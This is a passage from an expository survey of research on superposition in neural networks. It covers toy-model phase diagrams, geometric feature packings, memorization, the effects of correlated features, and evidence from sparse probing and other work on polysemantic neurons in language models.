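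The kurtosis multiplies only the first part of the loss, so interference matters relatively less as features become sparser. Once the lengths of the directions are optimal, the benefit of a little more capacity for feature i is

2 [ (k − 1)vᵢ / ((k − 3)Cᵢ + 2) ]²

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. If k is above 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. If k is below 3, the denominator shrinks as capacity grows, so returns increase and each feature gets a full dimension or nothing. At k = 10, the first small increment of capacity is worth about 20 times as much as the last, while at k = 2 it is worth a quarter as much.

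Suppose that there are six features and three dimensions, with k = 10. Five features have importance 1 and the sixth has importance V. The sixth gets a full dimension if

V ≥ (k − 1)(N − 1) / [(k − 3)(D − 1) + 2(N − 1)] = 45/24 = 1.875

where N = 6 is the number of features and D = 3 is the number of dimensions. It gets nothing if

V ≤ 2(N − 1) / [(k − 3)D + 2(N − 1)] = 10/31 ≈ 0.32

Between these limits, the feature's capacity rises smoothly, from about 0.14 of a dimension at V = 0.5 to exactly half at V = 1, where all six features are alike, and about 0.80 at V = 1.5. As the features become even sparser, the lower limit falls towards zero and the upper limit rises towards 2.5. At k = 3, both limits are at V = 1, so the feature's capacity jumps from zero to a full dimension as soon as it becomes more important than the others.

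These numbers can't be applied directly to Elhage and colleagues' diagram, because "importance" means something different in each model. In the Redwood model it is a coefficient in the task, and the loss from ignoring a feature grows with the square of that coefficient. The threshold of 3 also applies only to this particular loss and to features that average zero, so it isn't a general test for superposition. Both models still have the same layout, in which a feature far more important than the rest gets its own dimension, a feature far less important gets none, and sparse features in between share dimensions.

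The phase diagrams differ at the borders between regions. In the Redwood model, only dense features switch abruptly between being ignored and getting a full dimension. This abrupt change ends at a critical point, k = 3, where every way of dividing the capacity budget that uses all the dimensions is equally good. For sparser features, capacity changes continuously with importance, so they move into and out of superposition gradually, though the rate of change still shifts suddenly at the edges of the superposition region.

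### What depends on the model

In the comment published with the 2022 paper, Sachan reported that the phase diagrams look "quite different depending on the activation function", and suggested that some functions encourage polysemantic neurons more than others. In the full comparison, Scherlis and colleagues trained both toy models with squaring, the ReLU, and the GeLU (a smoother relative of the ReLU), and found less striking differences. In the Redwood model, all three functions gave diagrams with the same general shape, which changed sharply for dense features and gradually for sparse ones.

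In Elhage and colleagues' model, a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2 over a large part of the map, because two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions, whereas in the Redwood model it changes steadily from 0 to 1. The region of superposition is also narrower in the Redwood model. With six features in three dimensions, Elhage and colleagues' model sometimes stored a feature in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than any other. This did not happen in the Redwood model, or in Elhage and colleagues' model with five dimensions instead of three.

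Scherlis and colleagues explained the plateau at 1/2 by working out every way to use a layer's capacity fully. In each case, the features fall into blocks, and a feature can interfere only with others in its own block because different blocks are at right angles. Elhage and colleagues' model tends to form many small blocks, such as two features pointing in opposite directions along a single dimension. The Redwood model puts all its partly stored features into one large block.

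The capacities in a block have to add up to a whole number of dimensions, so small blocks restrict how a network can divide its capacity. But they let the network lengthen or shorten the directions in one block without affecting the other blocks. A large block allows almost any division of capacity, but each feature's capacity then fixes the length of its direction, up to an overall scale. This doesn't hurt the Redwood model, because its loss favours exactly that relationship.

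The block structure also affects how hard a network is to interpret. If the blocks are small, one can choose axes that each mix only a few features, but in one large block every axis may mix many, even if the total amount of superposition is the same. Scherlis and colleagues suggested that polysemanticity might therefore be controlled through the choice of architecture.

Later work on a more modern architecture also found that the sharp borders depend on the model. A mixture-of-experts network contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that sends each input to only a few of them. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared toy versions that had one active expert at a time with ordinary networks that had two features in one dimension, three in one, and three in two. All the ordinary networks showed clear phase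 changes, confirming the original finding. In the mixture-of-experts networks, the changes became more continuous as the number of experts grew. At sparsities between about 0.5 and 0.7, neighbouring points on some of the maps showed a mixture of ignored, shared and dedicated features, apparently because these strategies had similar losses.

Part of this effect comes from the added dimensions. Chaudhari and colleagues kept the size of the active expert fixed, so each added expert made the whole network larger. Two experts with one dimension each have two dimensions in total, enough for two features without any sharing. The experiment shows that the original phase diagram does not describe each expert separately, but it can't distinguish the effect of routing from that of size.

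### Sparse features and unfinished training

The high-sparsity region of the phase diagram is the most relevant to language models, whose features are probably rare, but it is also where experiments most easily go wrong. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained networks with 20 dimensions and between 20 and 160 equally important features. With 20 features, each can have its own dimension, so superposition is unnecessary. Yet at 99% sparsity, about 82% of the features appeared to be sharing dimensions after 1,500 training steps, and none were after 8,000. Rare features occur in few training examples, so the network learns them slowly, and half-learned directions still overlap. Drawing a phase diagram with the same number of training steps at every point therefore risks mistaking slow learning for superposition.

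Bal also reported a possible new regime, called "diffuse sharing". With 160 features at 99% sparsity, each feature seemed to have only 0.08 of a dimension, which was below Bal's cutoff for an ignored feature. But the features' directions had an average squared length of 1.40, so the network was clearly storing them. The mismatch comes from Bal's formula, which divides ‖Wᵢ‖² by the sum of (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)², whereas Elhage and colleagues first scale Wᵢ to length one in the sum. Correcting for this multiplies 0.08 by 1.40 and gives about 0.11. An equal share of 20 dimensions among 160 features is 0.125, so this looks like ordinary superposition, with about eight features per dimension.

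The same formula can assign a full dimension to a feature of almost zero length, which casts doubt on Bal's figures for dedicated features in crowded networks. At zero sparsity, the figure is 100% even for 160 features in 20 dimensions, where at most 20 features can each have their own dimension. This doesn't affect the warning about training time, which is based on the networks that had room for every feature.

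### From a few features to ten thousand

The original phase diagrams follow one extra feature in a tiny network. In September 2026, three MIT researchers asked what happens to all the features when there are thousands. Their paper, *Emergent phases of superposition*, varies the width (the number of dimensions) and the density of the features. Its main experiment has 10,000 features, of which 50 are present in an average input.

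In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had almost no length, although all the features were equally important and equally common. As the width grew, more features gained substantial length, until the network stored them all. The paper calls this a transition from partial to full representation. The fraction of features stored approaches 100% continuously, without a final jump.

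Their explanation uses the same trade-off as the two-feature case. The cost of leaving out a feature does not depend on the width, whereas interference grows with the number of other features present and falls as the network gets wider. When n features have an average of E present at once, the two costs balance at a width of roughly

m* ~ E log(n/E)

For 50 active features out of 10,000, the formula gives a width of about 265. The trained networks stored every feature at widths of 350 and above, so the formula is a fair guide to the scale, though it is meant for much larger systems. It has the same form as the compressed sensing limit. Below the critical width, the loss depends mainly on the features left out and falls slowly as the network widens. Well above it, the loss comes from interference and falls in proportion to 1/m. If some features are more common than others, the network tends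 to store the common ones first and give them more room. This raises the critical width but lowers the loss.

The study finds two of the original diagram's three phases, in which features are either left out or stored in superposition. The third, in which features have their own dimensions, disappears when features are sparse and equally important. Even the narrow networks store more features than they have dimensions. A network with one feature per dimension can always do better by storing another feature in the opposite direction to an existing one. At the main experiment's density of 0.5%, the benefit is about 200 times the harm. But the study does not vary importance, so it can't rule out that an especially important feature would get its own dimension, as it does in the earlier diagrams.

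It also changes how to read the original phase diagram. There, a feature's density and importance determine what happens to it, except where different arrangements are equally good. In a large network below the critical width, one feature can be stored while another with the same density and importance is left out. The theory instead predicts the proportion of features that the network stores, which changes gradually even though each feature is either clearly stored or clearly left out. The term "phase transition" is also closer to its technical meaning here, since the paper describes a sharp transition that exists only in the limit of a very large system.

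The theory treats interference as normally distributed random noise, and the paper presenting it does not check whether the results extend to other architectures or losses. For evidence beyond the toy model, the paper cites an April 2026 study by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka, who trained narrow networks to imitate a language model. Below a critical width, the loss of these networks levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attributed to discarded features. The critical width followed the same E log(n/E) rule. This support is indirect because the number of features in a language model is an estimate.

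## Do the geometric packings appear outside the toy model?

In the toy models, features that share dimensions form triangles, tetrahedra and other regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were "too elegant to be true" of networks in general, and later work mostly supports that suspicion. The full range of shapes has appeared mainly in small models whose features are independent and similar to one another. In networks trained on text, related features cluster together, and most pairs of feature directions are nearly perpendicular.

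### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues measured sharing with a quantity they called feature dimensionality, which is the same as Redwood's capacity:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length one. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the network stores the feature. The bottom measures how much all the features together use its direction. If every direction already has length one, the top is 1 and feature i adds 1 to the bottom, so only the squared overlaps with the other features need to be calculated.

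| Shape | Features and dimensions | Overlaps with the other features | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 in 1 | −1 | 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 in 2 | −1/2, twice | 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 in 3 | −1/3, three times | 1/(1 + 3/9) = 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 in 2 | 0.31, twice; −0.81, twice | 1/(1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5 |

In each of these shapes, all the features are in the same position, so each gets an equal share of the dimensions.

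The main experiment had 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and the researchers trained models at many levels of sparsity. They first calculated the average number of dimensions per feature by dividing 30 by the total squared length of all the directions, a total that roughly equals the number of features stored. As features became sparser, this average stayed near 1 for a while, then dropped to about 1/2 and stayed there over a wide range of sparsity, where the features formed opposite pairs. When the researchers plotted each feature separately, they found more of these levels, with features clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for those the network left out. The 3/8 level came from a square antiprism, which looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees and holds eight features in three dimensions.

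Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons would settle if they repelled each other and could move only on the surface of a sphere. The resemblance comes from the toy model's loss. Suppose that only one feature is active at a time, the biases are zero, and the network stores a fixed number of features, all with directions of length one. The benefit from storing features is then constant, so training can lower the loss only by reducing interference. This amounts to spreading points over a sphere under an unusual rule for how strongly they repel each other. The antiprism is the most informative match, because eight electrons on a sphere settle into that shape rather than the more familiar cube.

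Five electrons on a sphere settle into a triangle around the equator with one electron at each pole. If five features in the toy model shared three dimensions equally, each would have a dimensionality of 3/5, but Elhage and colleagues found no cluster there. They found features at 2/3 and 1/2 instead, because the poles form a pair at right angles to the triangle. Geometers call this combination of smaller shapes a tegum product. Features in different parts of the product don't interfere, which limits how many errors can add up on one input. This structure may also explain why shapes from three-dimensional space turn up in a layer with 30 dimensions, since the layer can divide into many small blocks, as Redwood's analysis of capacity also found.

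### How much the shapes depend on the set-up

Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, soon added a note about when the shapes are clean. The structure often became neater when more features competed for the same space, especially at high sparsity. They called this competition "pressure" and said they had investigated it only briefly. Longer training also seemed to help.

Another comment, by Fred Zhang, then a PhD student at Berkeley, explained a different pattern. The dimensionalities of all the features seemed to add up to the number of dimensions when the features were packed efficiently, but the paper gave no reason. Zhang pointed to leverage scores, a tool from numerical linear algebra. For any direction x of length one, feature i accounts for a certain share of all the features' squared overlaps with x:

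(Wᵢ · x)² / Σⱼ (Wⱼ · x)²

The leverage score of feature i is its largest share for any choice of x. Leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions the features span, which is at most m. Dimensionality is the same share with x fixed as the feature's own direction, so it can't exceed the leverage score, and the dimensionalities can't add up to more than m. If the features are spread so evenly that the fraction's denominator is the same for every x, each feature's share is largest along its own direction. Its dimensionality then equals its leverage score, and the dimensionalities add up to exactly m.

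This argument requires the directions to be evenly spread, but not to form regular shapes. For example, 400 random directions of length one in 30 dimensions would each have a dimensionality of about 0.07, for a total of about 28. A total close to the number of dimensions, m, is therefore weak evidence of polygons or tetrahedra. The clustering of dimensionalities at particular fractions is better evidence, because random directions would not produce it.

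The shapes also change when the features differ. With five features in two dimensions, each present 5% of the time, the network forms a regular pentagon. The other four features move away from one that becomes more common and closer to one that becomes rarer. If a feature becomes rare enough, the network stops representing it and arranges the others as two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues saw this as a hopeful sign that less uniform networks might form distorted versions of the same shapes. But even this small experiment was hard to run, because gradient descent, the standard training method, often settled on a poor solution when there were only two dimensions. They had to fit each model several times and keep the best result.

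### Jumps between polygons

When a toy model trains, its loss often barely improves for long periods and then drops suddenly. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that features jumped from one dimensionality to another at these drops. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues explained the jumps using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights can have the same effect. They studied the limit of extreme sparsity, in which every input contains exactly one feature and the loss has an exact formula. With two dimensions, they proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has no slope in any direction, so training slows down near them.

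Chen and colleagues' main example had six features. A network can store five as a pentagon and leave out the sixth, with a loss of 0.069, or store all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.048. The hexagon is more accurate but also more complex. They measured complexity with the local learning coefficient, λ, which is higher when fewer changes to the weights leave the loss unaffected. In the pentagon, the unused feature's two weights and its bias can vary without affecting the loss. The hexagon fixes all three, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient, raising it from 7 to 8.5.

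The theory describes the Bayesian posterior, which gives the probability of each setting of the weights after n training examples. The more probable polygon is roughly the one with the lower value of

nL + λ log n

where L is the loss, suitably scaled. There is also a constant, which can differ between polygons. With few examples, the complexity term is large enough to favour the pentagon. The loss term grows faster as n increases, so the hexagon eventually becomes more probable. The theory put the switch at about 600 examples. When Chen and colleagues drew random samples from the posterior, they found it between 600 and 700.

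Gradient descent led to the same polygons by a less predictable route. The loss plateaued at the values of the critical points, as training moved from simple arrangements with a high loss to complex ones with a low loss. In some runs, a four-cornered arrangement became a pentagon. But Chen and colleagues never saw a pentagon become a hexagon, although the hexagon's loss is 30% lower. The arrangement a network learns can therefore depend on where training got stuck as well as on which arrangement has the lowest loss. They started many runs near a four-cornered arrangement to make the jumps easier to see, so these runs don't show how often each jump happens from an ordinary random start.

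### Polygons of training examples

The original toy models trained on an unlimited supply of new inputs. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) asked what happens when a network sees the same limited set repeatedly. The researchers suspected that superposition might explain how language models memorise text. Two memorised passages never occur at the same point, so they could share neurons without interfering, and the model would use fewer neurons than if it gave each passage its own.

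Their inputs had 10,000 features, each present 0.1% of the time, and they scaled every input to the same length. The network's hidden layer had two dimensions. When trained on a small number of examples, the network stored whole examples in superposition instead of features. Its feature directions looked disordered, but the training examples, plotted as points in the hidden layer, formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With T examples, each had a dimensionality of 2/T.

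With several thousand examples or more, the network stored five of the 10,000 features as a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Between these two regimes, its loss on new inputs rose before falling again. This pattern, called double descent, is surprising because more data would normally help. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, reproduced the overall pattern, though the changes occurred at different dataset sizes. Jermyn also found that networks with two dimensions began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. Changing the weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each training step, did not change this threshold.

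In another experiment, Jermyn trained the network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored this example as one corner of the pentagon, in place of the fifth feature. A memorised example and a general feature can evidently compete for the same space.

The middle regime worried the researchers because they could not describe it as features or examples in superposition. Six months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* reported that much of the disorder had come from poor optimisation. With better training, memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, after which learning features gave a lower loss. At that size, each feature appears about 500 times, so Jermyn's figure of ten appearances describes where the earlier training runs ended up, not the best solution. As the dataset grew past about 1,000 examples, the better-trained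 networks gradually switched from memorising single examples to memorising clusters of similar ones, with the points arranged in what the update called "triangles".

These results extend the geometry from features to training examples, but they also make it harder to find. A researcher who plotted only the feature directions of a network that had memorised its data would see no pattern, even though the training examples formed a perfect polygon. All of these networks were still toy models with made-up data, and most had only two dimensions.

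### Do wide networks need neat shapes?

Soon after the paper appeared, one reader suggested that large networks might not need regular shapes. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.03, compared with 0.31 or −0.81 in a pentagon. A wide network would therefore need little adjustment from training to keep interference low.

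Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) provided relevant evidence in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, which tried to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models get larger. They used the 2022 toy model with features that occurred at different frequencies and an average of one feature present per input. They controlled superposition separately from the data by adjusting the weight decay. Positive weight decay produced weak superposition, in which the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions. Negative weight decay, which pushed every feature's vector towards length one, produced strong superposition, in which the network stored all the features.

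In weak superposition, the loss came from the features that the network left out, so it depended on how common those features were. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/m^(α − 1), where m is the network's width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width would reduce the loss by only about 13%.

In strong superposition, the loss came from interference, and doubling the width roughly halved it. Liu and colleagues tested three very different patterns of feature frequency, with 10,240 features. They fitted the loss as 1/m raised to some power and found powers of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89. The explanation is geometric. If ν directions of length one share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them must be at least

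κ = √[(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))]

This is the Welch bound, which dates from 1974. When ν is much larger than m, κ is close to 1/√m. The loss from interference depends on squared overlaps, so it falls as 1/m.

A set of directions can reach this bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount, which is possible for at most m(m + 1)/2 directions. The trained toy models came fairly close to the bound. About m²/2 of the more common features had directions longer than 1, and their average squared overlap was near κ². Their overlaps also tended to be more uniform than those of random directions, so training had partly arranged them. The less common features had larger overlaps. When feature frequencies fell off steeply, with α above about 1.5, the less common features accounted for most of the loss and the 1/m rule no longer held.

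To compare this with real language models, Liu and colleagues needed directions whose meaning they already knew, so they used the last table of weights in each model, which contains one direction for every token (a word or part of a word) the model can output. They examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Every token had a direction of substantial length, and there were many more tokens than dimensions, so the models were in strong superposition by the toy model's standard. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the measurements were too noisy to fit a line. The part of the loss that depended on width fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. They calculated a power of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results for Chinchilla, a set of language models DeepMind trained to study scaling.

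The overlaps are good evidence that tokens share dimensions, but not that their directions form any particular shape. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared overlap is 0.00100 if the directions are random and cannot be lower than 0.00098, so even a perfect arrangement would reduce it by only 2%. A ReLU can remove negative overlaps, so a network might still gain something from choosing their signs. But the measured average is what we would expect if the early reader was right that wide networks can use almost any well-spread directions.

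The link between superposition and the loss is less certain. Larger language models usually have both wider layers and more of them, so the measured power reflects both changes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the losses due to width and depth fall at similar rates, but they did not measure depth separately. They also cite an earlier theory in which loss falls as 1/m because a wider network averages out more noise, instead of because of superposition, though they think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* accepts the empirical connection but says that the mechanism has not been established. Tokens are also only the most visible features of a language model, so the comparison doesn't show how a model arranges the more abstract features in its middle layers.

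### Features that occur together

The regular shapes also depend on features occurring independently, which is rarely true of real data. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. In the 2022 paper's experiments with correlated features, the toy models put those features at right angles to each other when there was enough room. With less room, the models put them close together, and with less still, merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where the ReLU could remove their interference.

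One experiment had six features in three pairs, and the two members of a pair always appeared together, though with unrelated values. When the pairs were rare, the network arranged the features' directions in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the pairs became more common, each gradually collapsed into a single direction, so the network could detect that a pair was present but not separate its two values. Elhage and colleagues noted that principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses data by keeping only the directions along which it varies most, would do the same.

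In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) first gave the toy network twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, with each feature most strongly correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle that matched the cycle. With six to ten, it formed opposite pairs like those in the 2022 paper. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension. The same data can produce a shape that reflects correlations or one that minimises interference, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

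They then trained the network on about 1.6 million blocks of Wikipedia text, each made of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block. Each word was a feature, so the researchers still knew the features in advance, but the correlations between them came from actual writing. The network was otherwise the same as the original toy model.

In this network, interference was often useful. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so when both words were present, "December" increased the network's output for "Christmas". The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, with seasonal words near the months they usually accompany. If all the months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out, so the network did not wrongly output that word. A decoder with no ReLU could recover 98% of the months'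 variance from the layer, even though none of their directions were at right angles.

Words connected with the Beatles give an even clearer example. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely recovered it. In real passages, the network's output explained more than half of the variance in whether the word appeared. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias helped prevent the network from reconstructing it by mistake. The network was using context to predict the word as well as storing it, which the original account of interference as noise does not cover.

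Weight decay helps explain when this happens. If a network stores 10,000 independent features with directions of length one, their squared lengths add up to 10,000. A solution that relies only on the main correlations needs a total equal only to the number of dimensions, which might be 200. Weight decay penalises large totals, so it favours the solution that relies on correlations. In line with this, words clustered clearly by meaning in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay. Features in Liu and colleagues' model are independent, so the network has no correlations to exploit, and weight decay mainly makes it drop features.

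Different features in one network can also follow different rules, so a network may have no single geometry. In a model with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. As the researchers increased the width, the representations of the months reached right angles while those of the Roman numerals from one to ten were still in an ordered pattern.

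Correlations also affect whether separately trained networks arrange their features in the same way. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared small networks trained to distinguish several classes, with ten networks for each type of correlation. It measured how closely the networks agreed on which pairs of classes overlapped and by how much, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For 30 classes in 10 dimensions, the average was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 when they were correlated in pairs, and 0.88 when the correlations extended across all of them. Networks with a low score can still have formed the same shape, because two networks can both form a pentagon but assign the classes to different corners. Correlations remove much of this variation by making some neighbours better than others.

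Correlated data can lead different networks to group the same features together, which limits a method Elhage and colleagues had considered for finding polysemantic neurons by comparing networks. If each network grouped unrelated features at random, a combination that appeared in only one of them would suggest a polysemantic neuron. But a combination that appears in several networks could also come from correlated data, so agreement between them doesn't show that a neuron has a single meaning.

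*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which arises because space is limited, from structural interference, which arises because features are related. In its example, the features for a hand game interfere with each other, as do the features for a coin, but the two sets do not interfere with one another. The paper argues that methods that treat every feature as an independent direction lose this information. It groups features by the parts of the space they occupy together instead of only comparing them in pairs.

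The work on correlations can explain some patterns in language models that the 2022 paper's geometry did not. Anthropic's studies of its own models found that features with related meanings had similar directions, whereas the toy models spread independent features as far apart as possible. Other researchers found the months and the days of the week arranged in circles. Prieto and colleagues reproduced both the clusters and the circles from word correlations alone. Their network recorded only which words occur in a passage, not their order or grammar, so the result shows that correlations can produce these patterns, but not that they do so in language models.

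A shape can even appear without any superposition. In another experiment by the same group, a network learned the relative positions of 1,000 large US cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. But the cities still formed a map in the network's activation space, because it had learned two coordinates for each city and needed them for the task. Accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only these coordinates, and to 22% when they removed only the coordinates. The map therefore comes from two ordinary features with varying values, not from 1,000 city features packed into a small space. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the items in a shape tend to occur together in the data, as months do and these cities did not, before treating the shape as a sign of superposition.

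## Do real networks store and compute in superposition?

People who say that a trained network "uses superposition" may mean that its neurons are polysemantic, that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, or that the network computes with features whose directions overlap. These claims need different evidence. Polysemantic neurons are easy to find in language models. Some evidence suggests that features outnumber dimensions, but most of what researchers know about computation in superposition comes from theory and small models.

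### What each claim requires

To show that a neuron is polysemantic, a researcher has to find unrelated inputs that activate it. This method can wrongly classify a neuron as polysemantic or as having a single meaning. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, the September 2026 survey, cites a 2021 study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the texts that most strongly activated particular neurons. They found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons, so a neuron can look as if it has one clear meaning when it doesn't.

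The opposite mistake is to count related things as unrelated. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons most active on positive film reviews with the 30% most active on negative ones. The two sets shared more than 60% of their neurons, compared with the 30% expected by chance. They took this as a sign of high polysemanticity, but a neuron that responds to both kinds of review may simply detect film reviews. They also counted the coordinates of each layer's hidden state as neurons. No activation function acts on those coordinates separately, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with them.

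*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* sets two conditions for superposition. The features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. To show that features outnumber dimensions, a researcher must also count the recoverable features.

Whether a network appears to store features in superposition can depend on the decoder used to recover them. If two features form an antipodal pair, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, a decoder with a ReLU explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 99% at p = 1%. The best linear decoder explains 50%, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear decoders might wrongly conclude that the network had not stored the features properly.

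A feature may have no effect on what the network does next, even if a researcher can read it perfectly. The survey therefore grades claims about a feature on six levels.

| Claim about a feature | What the evidence has to show |
|---|---|
| The activations carry information about it | Some decoder predicts it better than a guess made without the activations |
| It is accessible | A stated type of decoder recovers it to a set accuracy |
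| Its direction is known | The method finds the direction itself, apart from its sign and length |
| A reconstruction can replace the activations | The model behaves the same way after the swap |
| The network uses it | Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour by the claimed route |
| The explanation is faithful | It predicts the results of new interventions |

A set of features is in superposition only if every feature in it meets the "accessible" level. A claim that a network computes with overlapping features requires evidence that the network uses them.

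### Sparse probing in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran an early test for superposition in language models in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They studied seven models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and more than 100 features in ten categories, including the language of a text, parts of speech and people's occupations. For each feature they trained sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use the activations of a limited number of neurons in a layer to predict whether the feature is present. By lowering the limit, sometimes to a single neuron, they could see how widely the feature was spread across the layer.

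In the early layers they looked for compound words such as "social security", which the model receives as two separate tokens. They wanted neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not when either word appeared without the other. For each of 21 compounds they found many neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly. In a much larger body of text, however, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

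Gurnee and colleagues then added the activations of three neurons that all responded to "social security". The sum separated that phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed. Each neuron also responded to its own set of unrelated phrases, so only "social security" strongly activated all three.

Phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because they are never active together. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs, but only one of them can end at any given position in a text. Gurnee and colleagues also worked out how an idealised network would recognise phrases in superposition, and found that its neurons would have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, the first quarter of the layers fitted this pattern much better than the rest.

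In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons seemed to detect the general context of a passage, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One neuron fired on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the word. Setting a French neuron to zero raised loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000. It hardly affected loss on other text.

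This contrast resembles the toy models, where important features get their own neurons and rare ones share neurons. But it is hard to prove that a neuron has only one meaning. The French neurons also fired on French names in English text, and a random sample of text could easily miss a very rare second meaning.

It is also hard to prove that several neurons hold a feature in superposition. Suppose one neuron detects living people, another detects women and a third detects footballers. A probe for living female footballers would fail with one neuron and succeed with three, although each neuron has a single clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues called this composition and warned that their probes could not easily distinguish it from superposition. The unrelated phrases that activate the compound-word neurons make superposition more likely, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* leaves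 open the possibility that each compound is a combination of finer features. The study also didn't try to count features, and 21 compounds can't show that a layer of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, which has 8,192 neurons, represents more features than it has neurons.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tried to estimate the total. They used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer's activations into learned features, and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation. They defined the effective number of features as

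F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares, F, the effective number of features, is 4. If one has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is only about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than neurons.

In toy models, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with the known answer. In the smallest Pythia model, it was highest in the early MLP layers and then declined, which agrees with the probing results. In small networks that had learned algorithmic tasks, it stayed at or below 1 even when the researchers compressed the networks. They thought this was probably because the inputs were not sparse, as the original theory would predict. However, the measure depends on the sparse autoencoder finding the features that the network actually uses.

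### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, presents superposition as one of several hypotheses about why neurons are polysemantic. Another is that a network has room for every feature but its feature directions don't line up with the neurons.

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues found another cause, which they called incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights are random before training, so each feature is connected slightly more strongly to some neurons than to others. Training methods that encourage sparse activations can strengthen a feature's largest connection and weaken the rest until the feature depends on one neuron. If two features start with their largest connections to the same neuron, both may come to depend on it, even when other neurons are free.

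A simple calculation shows how often chance alone would cause such collisions. If n features each pick one of m neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that pick the same neuron is

n(n − 1)/2m

With 1,000 features and 1,000 neurons, about 500 pairs of features share a neuron. About 264 neurons have two or more features, and 368 have none. With 10,000 neurons for the same 1,000 features, about 50 pairs still share one. The layer would need about 500,000 neurons to bring the expected number of pairs below one. These figures describe the layer before training, which may separate some of the pairs.

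Incidental polysemanticity, like superposition, should mainly affect sparse features, because features can share a neuron with little interference only if they seldom occur together. This makes the two hard to tell apart by looking at neurons. Widening the layer is a better test. Polysemantic neurons should disappear once every feature has room if lack of space is the only cause, but should become rarer only gradually if chance also plays a part, as in the calculation. Lecomte and colleagues presented their account as compatible with the usual one, and a real network could have both kinds of polysemantic neuron.

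Noise during training may also make neurons polysemantic. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, can lead a network to store copies of a feature in several places, so each neuron takes part in more features. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the effective number of features, so a network can have less superposition by their measure while its neurons become more polysemantic.

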